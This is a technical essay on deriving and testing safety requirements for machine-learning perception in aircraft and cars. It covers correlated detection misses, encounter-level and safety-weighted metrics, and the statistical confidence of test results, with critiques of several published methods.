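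Suppose that the network either recognises a sign in all of its images or misses it in all of them. With a miss rate of 10%, the component then misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. The worst case is higher. A thousand signs produce 12,000 images, of which the network misses 1,200. Seven misses are enough to lose a sign, so the component could lose as many as 171 of the thousand signs.

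The following invented networks show how little the miss rate per image reveals by itself.

| Network | Images missed | Pattern of misses | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Scattered at random | 1 in 20,000 |
| B | 10% | Every image of one sign in ten | 1 in 10 |
| C | 1% | Every image of one sign in a hundred | 1 in 100 |
| D | 42% | The first five images of every sign | None |

Network C has a recall of 99% and misses 200 times as many signs as network A. Network D fails the recall requirement by a wide margin, perhaps because it can't read signs at long range, but it always recognises them in time.

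Research on road vehicles suggests that real misses are often closer to B and C than to A. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), Motro and Ghosh call independence unrealistic for detectors that process many images in quick succession. They describe a car that a laser-based detector lost for three time steps, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Before the misses, a tracker (software that follows objects from one image to the next) had calculated a 99.9% probability that the car existed. Three misses in a row reduce that probability to 11% if the tracker assumes independent misses with a probability of 5%, but only to 87.5% if it allows for misses that persist. Allowing for persistence improved tracking with all three detectors they tested.

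The length of a gap in detection also affects how a vehicle behaves. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), simulated cars following another vehicle had fewer collisions as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. How long the car went without detecting the other vehicle had a much larger effect.

### Does Pai's reply work?

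Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and offers two arguments for keeping the formula. One is that engineers use it only to set the requirements. They can't use it to verify the component, which they must test with realistic, correlated images.

This works if the tests check the whole component against its requirement, which is to miss fewer than one sign in 5,000. Network B would fail such a test almost immediately. But even with no misses, the engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches to reach 95% confidence that a component meets the requirement.

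The other argument is that random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. Pai concludes that requirements derived from random behaviour are the minimum, and that any network that meets them will also meet the safety target. This is wrong for the recall requirement. Network C easily exceeds a recall of 0.9, yet it misses 50 times as many signs as the limit allows. Pai's conclusion holds only because the full list of requirements includes the limit on missed signs, which is the safety target itself.

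A per-image requirement alone therefore can't support the target unless it is extremely strict. The target allows the component to miss 200 signs out of a million. The component misses a sign only if the network misses at least seven images of it, so a network that misses fewer than 1,400 of the 12 million images can't exceed the limit, however the misses are spread across signs. This corresponds to a per-image recall of about 99.99%. Developers may not be able to reach that recall, and requiring it would rule out many networks that are safe enough.

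The recall of 0.9 is still useful as a design target, because developers can measure it early, on single images, and reject a network that is unlikely to pass the tests on whole approaches. But in the safety case, the evidence for the component's claim has to come from those tests.

Developers could also divide the budget by the kind of miss. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) sets aside a separate share of the permitted risk for situations where a robot's detector can't work reliably, then makes cautious allowances for correlation in the rest. In Pai's example, random misses at 10% per image use 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the budget for each sign. The remaining 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ would allow the network to persistently miss about one sign in 6,700. The developers would then investigate how many signs are so faded, backlit or overgrown that the network never recognises them.

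Herd and colleagues estimate reliability separately for each situation. This solves only part of the problem, because they treat the results within a situation as repeated trials with a roughly constant failure probability, and a faded sign on a clear day could still cause 12 misses in a row.

### False alerts

The requirements still cover only half of the top event in the fault tree. Pai considers only approaches to a real sign and assumes that nothing else in view could be mistaken for one. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false positives makes the requirements too optimistic.

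Misses and false alerts share an error budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. If all misses are random, they use 10⁻⁴, which leaves 3 × 10⁻⁴ for false alerts. A miss can happen only at the two signs the aircraft passes per flight, but a false alert can happen at any time. In ten minutes of taxiing, the component examines about 500 separate sets of 12 images, so it must wrongly confirm a sign in no more than one set in 1.7 million. A red and white advertisement that the network mistakes for a No Entry sign could trigger an alert every time an aircraft passes it.

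### Counting the misses that cause a crash

For cars, Salay and colleagues propose a template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It connects a limit on crashes to errors in single frames, where a frame is one camera image or laser scan. The engineers first look for hazardous patterns of errors, such as a run of misses while the car approaches a stationary vehicle. The risk from each pattern is a product of three factors:

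risk = how often the situation occurs × how often the errors occur in it × how often they then cause a crash

The total risk is the sum of the risks from all identified patterns, plus an allowance for any that the engineers overlooked. Salay and colleagues suggest basing this allowance on an American list of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, so the allowance would be the remaining 0.6%. They acknowledge that this assumes data on human drivers also apply to automated cars. An automated car that brakes for shadows, for example, might crash in ways that human drivers rarely do.

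The case study follows one pattern from start to finish. An automated car travelling at 40 km/h must detect a stationary car ahead, using a laser scanner that runs at ten frames per second.

1. The car's tracker remembers the stationary car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames.
2. At the worst moment, a crash becomes unavoidable if the car stops braking for 0.48 seconds, which is another five frames. A crash therefore takes at least 14 misses.
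3. On recorded data, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. With a margin for sampling error, the researchers use 6.7% and 11.0%.
4. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. Using the same kind of sum as Pai, they calculate that the probability of 14 or more misses is at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones.
5. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total, so the weighted figure is about 10⁻⁴ per approach.
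6. They assume a stationary car at every intersection, with 500 metres between intersections, and treat every pattern with 14 or more misses as a crash. The final bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

The bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ is on the probability that a randomly chosen frame is the moment of a crash, so it can't be compared directly with the European Union's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. An hour of driving has 36,000 frames, so the bound is equivalent to 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours. The real rate should be lower, because most intersections have no stationary car in the way and scattered misses often do no harm. Still, the bound is far too high to support a claim that the car is safe. Salay and colleagues don't say what would be acceptable and leave that to the safety case for the whole vehicle.

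Crowded scenes account for 89% of the bound, even though the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them than in ordinary scenes. The researchers had only 67 crowded scenes, too few for a precise estimate, so they had to add a large margin. If more data confirmed that the detector does as well in crowded scenes as in ordinary ones, the bound would fall by a factor of about eight without any change to the detector. The calculation therefore shows which missing evidence has the largest effect on the result.

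The case study also assumes that misses are independent from one frame to the next. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector will probably keep missing in every later frame if it misses them once. If that is true of one stationary car in a thousand, it adds 10⁻³ per approach, ten times the figure for all other causes together.

Their template allows for this because engineers can use a different formula for each condition. For example, they could treat errors caused by rain as independent and errors caused by a car's reflective surface as persistent. The case study doesn't do so, but the researchers plan to add separate formulas for typical and unusual cars.

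The count of 14 misses is specific to this car. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the scenario with the same nine misses for the tracker and five for the crash. A developer with a faster car or a different tracker would have to work out new numbers.

### Putting the length of an error into the requirement

In the University of York's *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues limit how long an error may last in a system that keeps a car in its lane on an American highway at 31 m/s (about 112 km/h). A learned model detects the lane markings, a tracker estimates the car's position between them, and a controller steers.

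| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Any error above 0.66 m in the car's sideways position lasts at most 143 frames in a row; the permitted probability of failure is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker relies on earlier detections for at most 0.94 seconds |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
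| Model | Mean squared error of the detected markings below "0.66 m" |

The limit is 143 frames because a wrong position that lasts that long could take the car out of its lane, whereas a wrong position in a single frame hardly affects the steering.

Shahbeigi and colleagues also treat persistent errors differently from Pai. They argue that if a certain input always makes the model fail, no probability can make that acceptable, and the developers have to remove the fault. If validation reveals a reproducible failure, the developers have to repeat the safety process. Network C would therefore fail as soon as a tester found one sign that it could never recognise.

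For errors that tend to persist but aren't certain to, they use a growth model in which each error makes the next one more likely by a factor of 1.05. They calculate that the machine-learning model may be wrong in at most 2.7% of frames, an accuracy of 0.973. They don't print the formula, but multiplying 143 probabilities, each 1.05 times the one before, reproduces their result. If that is what they did, the calculation is flawed, because the probability passes 1 at the 76th frame and exceeds 27 by the last. The flaw makes the limit stricter than the growth model justifies, so it isn't dangerous in itself, but it makes 0.973 an unreliable estimate of the accuracy needed when errors are correlated. They also give no source for the factor of 1.05.

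They then set the actual requirement at 0.889, which allows errors in 11.1% of frames, four times as many. They justify this by citing protective measures elsewhere in the system and the results of offline validation, but they don't show how these lead to 0.889. This is the weakest step in the derivation, because a reader can't trace the final number back to the vehicle's failure limit.

The recall and precision requirements come from the stricter limit of 2.7%, but a model can meet both and still exceed that limit. Suppose 950 of 1,000 frames contain a lane marking. The model finds 866 of them, misses 84 and reports four markings that don't exist. Its recall is 0.912, its precision 0.995 and its accuracy 0.912, so it meets all three requirements even though it is wrong in 8.8% of frames. This case is realistic on a highway, where nearly every frame contains a marking.

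The position requirement gives a mean squared error in metres, but mean squared error is measured in square metres. A value of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement allows.

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations needed to support their numbers to later work. Their format for writing requirements is more immediately useful. It has separate fields for the operating conditions, the measure, its limit, the number of consecutive inputs and the permitted probability of failure. Developers start with one set of conditions, such as sunny weather, and add others until they have covered the operational design domain.

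Pai's requirement could be written the same way: "At airports in daylight and dry weather, the network shall miss a No Entry sign in no more than six of the 12 images of an approach, with a failure probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign." A tester would then know to test whole approaches instead of single images, and would need separate results for rain and darkness.

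## Which performance measures track safety?

Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 100 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test, so both have a recall of 0.9. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 pedestrians are within braking distance, so close that the car has to brake at once.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed within braking distance (100 pedestrians) | 10 | 60 |
| Missed farther away (900 pedestrians) | 90 | 40 |
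| Recall within braking distance | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Recall farther away | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Overall recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Detector B misses six in ten of the people the car is about to hit. Its average recall doesn't show this because distant pedestrians outnumber close ones by nine to one, and B is slightly better than A at finding distant ones. If the testers added another 9,000 distant pedestrians and both detectors performed as before, B's recall would rise to 0.95 while A's stayed at 0.90. B would then look better than A, although it would be no safer than before.

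### How an error becomes a hazard

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes a chain of causes that leads from a model's weaknesses to a hazard. For a pedestrian in a dark coat, it could look like this:

1. The training images contain few people in dark clothes.
2. The model is therefore bad at recognising them. Burton calls such a weakness an insufficiency.
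3. A woman in a dark coat steps into the road at dusk. This is the triggering condition, the input that exposes the insufficiency.
4. The model misses her.
5. The processing after the model doesn't make up for the miss, and the car fails to brake.

Recall measures only the fourth step, and its value depends on how many dark coats are in the test set. It leaves out the fifth step. Burton wants developers to measure what share of each type of error the rest of the system catches. For example, if a model misses 4% of pedestrians and a second sensor catches half of those misses, the system misses 2%. A model that misses 10% is safer if the second sensor catches 90% of its misses, because the system then misses only 1%.

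The chain also explains why some errors matter more than others. Later processing can often filter out an isolated error, but a run of errors is harder to detect. Burton also expects misses to be harder to correct than false positives, and often more dangerous. He therefore sees limited value in the usual summaries of precision and recall, such as the area under a curve. These summaries also average over many confidence thresholds, while a car normally uses only one.

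Burton says developers must argue that the property they measure clearly correlates with the failures that remain, though he offers a framework and doesn't test any measure himself. Researchers have proposed many safety measures without checking for this correlation.

### Scoring whole encounters

Counting encounters instead of images can make a performance measure track harm more closely. In Burton's example criterion, the detector must find each pedestrian within a critical range often enough, and accurately enough, in any sequence of N images to avoid a collision. He leaves the numbers to the developer.

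SMIRK's limit on repeated misses and the runway sign requirement work similarly. All three criteria can fail a detector that misses several times in a row and pass one with the same recall whose misses are scattered.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores a car's actions image by image. The paper's system processes each camera image at low resolution, then reprocesses at high resolution only the areas where an object could affect the car's next action. In 97.5% to 98.7% of images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and two similar collections, it chose the same action as a system that used high resolution everywhere. Its F1 score for braking, which combines precision and recall, was six to seven points higher than that of a system that used the same number of pixels but shrank each image evenly.

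Per-image agreement can be high even when the system fails an encounter. If the car has to brake for a pedestrian in 20 of 1,000 images, a system that never brakes still chooses the right action in 98% of them. Its F1 score for braking would be zero, because F1 doesn't count the images in which the car rightly keeps going. The agreement figure also compares the system with another detector, so an image counts as agreement even if both miss the same pedestrian.

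*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) scores what happens when a car acts on its detections. The researchers feed the output of several detectors to two planners, the software that chooses the car's path, in a simulation based on recorded traffic. An event is a success if the car has no at-fault collision, stays on the road, breaks no rule and doesn't stall. But even when the planners receive the true positions of all objects in view of the cameras, one succeeds in 89.7% of events and the other in only 56.8%. When the second planner fails, the detector may therefore not be the cause. The other road users follow their recorded paths, so they can't brake or swerve to avoid the car.

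A pass/fail score also counts a collision at 5 km/h the same as one at 50 km/h, which is a drawback for a safety case.

### Giving dangerous misses more weight

A weighted measure counts some misses more than others. If each pedestrian within braking distance counts ten times as much as a distant one, detector A still has a recall of 0.90, but B falls to 0.66. With a weight of two, B falls only to 0.85. Whether B passes can therefore depend on the weight, which the developer has to justify.

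Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, base their weights partly on time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until two road users would collide if they carried on as they are:

criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 · (TTC − 2.5)))

This gives a criticality of 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at two and a half seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. The method multiplies the criticality of each missed object by the likely severity of a collision, estimated from accident data. The worst miss then gets 16 times the normal weight and the second worst four times, so that many good detections can't cancel out one dangerous miss.

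In 159 simulated scenarios that each end in a collision, average recall was 0.95, but the object safety score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.70 and fell as low as 0.02. In one scenario, the detector never finds a car approaching from the left. Over 28 images, the safety score drops from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car gets closer, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

This shows that the score responds to the kind of miss it was designed for. Gamerdinger and colleagues used artificial detectors with programmed errors and didn't compare the scores of different detectors with their crash rates, so their results don't show whether detectors with better scores crash less often. They also note that ordinary performance and safety scores agree in most scenarios.

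*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that time to collision and similar measures treat only vehicles on a collision course as critical. If one car follows another five metres behind at the same speed, their time to collision is infinite, although the rear car will hit the front car if the front car brakes hard. Gamerdinger and colleagues partly address this by also measuring how close two road users will come to each other. They always treat a pedestrian as fully critical inside a circle with a radius of five to six metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.4 seconds, so the developer also needs a good rule for pedestrians outside the circle.

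Two groups of researchers have compared performance measures with simulated collisions. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and drove it along 36 city routes with each one. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report correlations from their own earlier simulations. Their measure, NDS-USC, penalises a detector for placing the near side of an object too far away, because the car may then brake too late. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) uses a similar distinction between safe and unsafe errors.

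The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with collisions. A value of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. The nuScenes Detection Score combines average precision with errors in estimating an object's position, size, heading and speed.

| Measure | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| Average precision, weighted towards near objects | 0.955 | not reported |
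| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| NDS-USC | not reported | 0.925 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | not reported |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.653 | not reported |

In each study, a measure that emphasises dangerous errors did best. But the correlation for plain average precision was 0.903 in one study and 0.699 in the other, so a correlation found with one car and simulator may not hold for another. Sixteen detectors are also too few to rank measures whose correlations are as close as 0.903 and 0.907. And a high correlation only means that a measure ranks detectors in roughly the right order, so the car could still crash too often with every one of the 16.

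Liao and colleagues also used a safety-weighted measure to train SparseDrive, a model that both detects objects and plans the car's path. The measure gives more weight to the side of each object nearest the car. In tests on nuScenes, the model's collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. Its nuScenes Detection Score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer who selected models by that score would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. The weights depend only on distance, and the researchers leave time to collision and road layout for later work.

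### Scoring the car's decision

Developers can find out which detection errors matter by running the planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and comparing the results. If the car would do the same thing either way, the error doesn't count. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced an influential measure of this type and found that people agreed with its results significantly more often than with those of existing measures.

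Agreement with people's judgements is weaker evidence of safety than fewer crashes. In the simulations by Schreier and colleagues, the two planner-based measures had the lowest correlations with collisions. One likely reason is that these measures count any change in the car's path. A detection error that moves the car half a metre away from a cyclist scores the same as one that moves it half a metre closer.

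Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, avoid this problem by comparing the car's decision with what the situation requires. Their simple braking controller considers objects in a corridor 2.4 metres wide and calculates how hard the car must brake to stop two metres behind the most urgent one. The controller then tells the car to keep its speed, slow down or brake hard. Their score penalises too little braking, unnecessary braking and changes of command.

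Running the same detector at high rather than low resolution on all 850 labelled nuScenes scenes changed the braking score in 2,893 of 34,149 images and worsened it in 47% of those. Overall, the higher resolution reduced the penalty by 1.1%, with a 95% interval from an 18% increase to a 17% reduction. On KITTI, another collection of recordings, it made 34% of the changed decisions worse but removed about half of the total penalty. Better detection therefore helped a lot on KITTI but had no clear effect on nuScenes.

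Better detection can lead to a worse decision. In one image, the detector finds a bus at high resolution that it missed at low resolution, which raises recall. The bus is outside the car's path, but the software estimates its position from a single camera and places it inside the path, so the car brakes hard.

The result also depends on the planner. On a smaller part of nuScenes, Pham Cong and Luong compared the braking controller with a learned planner. The higher resolution changed the score of both in 79 images, and in 40 of those it helped one and harmed the other. A developer who updates the planner therefore has to repeat the evaluation, even if the detector stays the same.

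Each score covers one decision at one moment, but a car that brakes slightly too late can often brake harder a moment later. Pham Cong and Luong continued the simulation for eight seconds in 70 cases where the resolution affected the outcome. The single-moment score correctly predicted whether the higher resolution would help or harm in 57% of these cases (interval 41% to 73%), which is not clearly better than chance.

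### A separate score for each situation

Developers can use these measures to find where a detector is weak only if they also break down the results. CUBICS, the method by Herd and colleagues, gives each component a contract for each situation, such as rain at night. The contract's assumptions state how likely the situation is, and its guarantee states how likely the component is to behave correctly in that situation.

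The guarantee is a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior assumption and changes as evidence arrives. If the component has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, the estimated probability of success is:

E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With no evidence, this gives 0.5. The method also reports an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2), which starts at 1 and shrinks as cases accumulate. If the car estimates an 80% chance that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The overall figure weights each situation's estimate by how often the situation occurs.

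Herd and colleagues simulated 5,000 cases with known failure rates in eight situations, and the estimates came close to the true values. They then trained an object detector, YOLOv12, on the BDD100K collection of driving images and tested it on 10,000 other images. They counted each person detected as a success and each person missed as a failure, so E is an estimate of recall.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
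|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Fog at dawn or dusk hardly affects the pooled figure. Leaving out all 22 cases would raise it by only 0.04 percentage points.

Herd and colleagues' own table shows low recall in fog at dawn or dusk, yet they use this situation as an example of one where recall "appears adequate" but needs more testing. If the 22 cases are independent, recall is probably between about 0.10 and 0.44, which is well below the pooled figure even at the top of the range. The cases may come from only a few images, which would widen the range, but there is no sign of adequate performance. A developer should collect more data and also either improve the detector or exclude this situation from the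 operational design domain (ODD).

Small categories are also sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the labels wrongly put 1% of the clear-day cases in the fog category, the estimated recall for fog would double to about 0.5. Herd and colleagues found the same tendency when they deliberately moved clear-day results into the fog category.

CUBICS wouldn't distinguish detectors A and B, because it counts near and distant misses alike. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting misses by severity or dividing situations more finely. But every new division multiplies the number of categories, and the 22 foggy cases are already too few to split by distance. Developers who want separate results for groups of people face the same problem. SMIRK's poor results for the construction worker didn't show in its average, and a breakdown by clothing, distance and light would need far more images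 of him.

### Braking for nothing

Recall does not take false positives into account, so a detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would have perfect recall. A car using it would keep braking on an empty road. SMIRK's developers treated unnecessary braking as a hazard in itself, so the safety case needs a separate limit on it.

In the smaller braking tests by Pham Cong and Luong, unnecessary braking made up 73% to 96% of the harm that the higher resolution caused. But on all 850 nuScenes scenes, too little braking made up 60% of the harm. That share fell to 23% when the researchers changed the scoring to allow for the vehicle ahead braking. Either hazard can therefore look larger, depending on the roads in the test and what the testers assume other drivers will do.

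Developers set a confidence threshold, the score a detection must reach before the car acts on it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed pedestrians but increases false alarms. The following figures are for an invented car, per million kilometres. They are based on the assumptions that one in ten missed pedestrians is seriously injured, and that needless hard braking causes one serious injury per 500 cases on busy roads and one per 5,000 on quiet roads.

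| Threshold | Missed pedestrians | Needless hard braking | Serious injuries, busy roads | Serious injuries, quiet roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 400 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 20 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

Of the three thresholds, the middle one is safest on busy roads and the lowest is safest on quiet roads. F1 can't identify either, because it weights misses and false alarms equally regardless of traffic.

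Burton suggests accepting some isolated false positives in exchange for fewer misses, because later processing can filter out isolated false positives. This works only if the false positives are in fact isolated. When Pham Cong and Luong required a detection to persist for three images, the share of changed decisions that got worse moved by at most 6.8 percentage points. Such a filter also delays the response to a real pedestrian. At ten images per second, waiting for two more images takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres.

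Sometimes no threshold meets every limit in the safety case. If the safety case allows the invented car four missed pedestrians and 50 cases of needless braking per million kilometres, the threshold may have to be below 0.4 to meet the first limit and above 0.4 to meet the second. The developers then need a better detector, another sensor or a narrower ODD.

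## How much can test results prove before deployment?

A detector that meets every limit in a test may still exceed them in service, because the test covers only a sample of what the detector will encounter. The safety case therefore needs an upper bound on the true failure probability, with a stated level of confidence, and not just the score measured on that sample.

A detector that misses five out of 100 pedestrians in a test and one that misses 50 out of 1,000 both have a measured miss rate of 5%. With 95% confidence, the true miss rate is below 10.2% for the first and below 6.3% for the second. If the requirement is a miss rate of at most 7%, only the second developer has shown, at that confidence level, that the detector meets it.

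The 95% is a property of the test, not of the detector. A detector with a true miss rate of 10.2% would miss five or fewer of 100 pedestrians in only 5% of tests. So a company that tests 20 such detectors should expect one to pass by luck.

### Thousands of encounters without a miss

The aircraft braking system may miss at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of No Entry signs, or one in 5,000, a limit that comes from the hazard analysis. If the true probability of missing a sign is p, the probability of n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want this to be no more than 5% for a component right at the limit:

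n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0002) ≈ 15,000

At two signs per flight, the component needs 7,500 flights to encounter 15,000 signs. If it misses one, the engineers need more encounters to reach the same confidence.

| Signs missed in the test | Encounters needed | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 23,700 | 1 in 23,700 |
| 2 | 31,500 | 1 in 15,700 |
| 3 | 38,800 | 1 in 12,900 |

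The engineers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 15,000 encounters and extend the test to 23,700 after a miss, they give the component two chances to pass. A component right at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A good component can also fail the test. A network that misses 10% of images at random misses one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the allowed rate, but it has about a 53% chance of missing at least one sign in 15,000 encounters. Developers therefore need a component much better than the target, or a test long enough to allow for a few misses.

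### A bound for single images

Pai also calculates how many images the engineers need to test the network by itself. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to be from the true average:

P(|true miss rate − measured miss rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of images and ε is the tolerance. If δ is the highest acceptable probability of exceeding the tolerance, the engineers need:

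n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

If misses are random, the network can miss up to 12.4% of images before the component exceeds its limit, but the test requires a miss rate of no more than 10%. Pai sets the tolerance at half the difference, 1.2 percentage points, and δ at 0.001, so the test needs 26,393 images. If the network misses 10% of them, the engineers can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is between 8.8% and 11.2%.

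Pai sets δ to 0.001 to match the order of magnitude of the safety target. But the target limits how often the alert fails, while δ limits how often a test misleads the engineers, so the target doesn't determine what δ should be.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors, and Pai calls the resulting number a pessimistic worst case. A normal approximation would need only about 6,800 images. The difference between the two methods is far greater for rare events. Hoeffding's inequality would require 184 million encounters to measure the rate of missed signs to within 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence.

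The test on 26,393 images puts an upper bound on the share of images that the network misses, while the test on 15,000 encounters puts one on the share of signs that the component misses. A network that misses every image of one sign in a hundred would easily pass the first test but almost certainly fail the second within the first few hundred signs.

### Independent and representative samples

Both calculations assume independent samples. If the engineers take 12 images from each approach, 26,393 images come from about 2,200 approaches. In the worst case, all 12 images of a sign succeed or fail together, and the test has only about 2,200 independent samples. The tolerance then grows from 1.2 to 4.2 percentage points, so with a measured miss rate of 10%, the true rate could be 14%, which is over the limit.

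Whole encounters can be dependent too. Suppose the aircraft makes 15,000 approaches without a miss, but to only 150 different signs. If success depends mainly on the sign, because some are faded or partly hidden, the engineers have effectively tested only 150 cases. They can claim with 95% confidence only that the component misses fewer than 2% of signs, and that limit is a hundred times the target.

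The samples must also be representative, with conditions occurring in the same proportions in the test as in service. If all 15,000 approaches take place in dry weather, the result applies only to dry weather. If a component meets 5% of its signs in rain and misses one in a hundred of those, its overall miss rate is two and a half times the target even if it never misses a sign in dry weather.

### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

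Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to get more out of each test example by also testing slightly altered versions of it. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate the probability that the network misclassifies the next input:

λ = Σ Op(i) · λ(i), summed over all cells i

Op(i) is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ(i) is the probability that the network gets an input from that cell wrong. The method has four steps:

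1. Make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels, so that all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate Op(i) from recorded data, by smoothing the recorded examples into a continuous distribution.
3. Estimate λ(i) by running the network on random inputs from the cell.
4. Add up the products and calculate an upper bound from the uncertainty of the estimates.

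The researchers first used artificial data, in which each input is a point in a square and the network sorts the points into two classes. For the main example, they divided the square into 62,500 cells.

| Data | Error on ordinary test data | Average error over cells | Weighted estimate of λ | Upper bound (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
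| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the main example, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common. Weighting helps because a plain average over cells counts common and rare inputs equally.

However, all three upper bounds are below the error on ordinary test data. With sparse data, the test error is almost ten times the estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the low figures to the robustness of the networks, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. Another likely reason is that, when a cell contains no labelled example, they take the network's own most common answer as correct. If the network gets the whole cell wrong, the method therefore counts the cell as right. The gap is widest with sparse data, which leave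 more cells empty. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that treating the network's most common answer as correct is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions.

The narrow bounds also depend on a column that the paper labels "variance" but that must contain standard deviations. If the values were variances, the bound in the main example would be 0.88% instead of 0.490%.

Images have too many possible cells to check them all, so the researchers compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers, estimate the frequencies from those, and test a random selection of cells. The upper bound then covers only the uncertainty from sampling cells. It assumes that errors in the estimates of Op(i) and λ(i) are negligible, which a safety case would have to justify separately.

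The method is more useful for comparing networks. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, raised the ordinary test error on a collection of small photographs from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated λ. On a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training cut mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that it may have made the detector less reliable. A developer who compared networks only on test error or only on robustness could therefore choose the less reliable one.

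### Dividing the target between testing and operation

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) starts from the target and calculates how much of it the tests have to support. The example is a component that recognises stop signs. The probability that it misses a sign without warning the rest of the system must be below 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, it must miss fewer than 149. This limit is about 0.15%, lower than the 0.2% target to allow for sampling error.

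They then add what happens in operation:

P(unsafe) ≤ t · (1 − o − d) + o · (1 − g)

- t is the upper bound on the miss probability from the tests.
- o is the probability that the car uses the component outside its intended scope, for example in another country.
- d is the share of misses that a runtime uncertainty estimate, or another check during operation, detects.
- g is the share of out-of-scope uses that the system detects.

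The formula treats every undetected use outside the scope as a failure, because nobody has tested the component there. The table shows how large t may be in the example.

| What the argument includes | Highest allowed t | With wrong labels on 0.1% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope use, o = 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Detection of misses, d = 0.30 | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
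| Location check by GPS, g = 0.495 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The figure of 0.30 comes from a hypothetical test in which the uncertainty estimate flags 85 of 200 misses, or 42.5%. From that result, the developers can claim with 99.99% confidence only that it flags about 30% of misses. A better detector makes this problem worse because it leaves fewer misses to test the uncertainty estimate on. If there are only ten misses and the estimate flags all of them, the developers can claim only 40% at the same confidence level.

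The figures for t and d also each have some chance of being wrong. At 99.99% confidence this hardly matters, but if the developers had 95% confidence in each, their confidence in the combined result could be as low as 90%.

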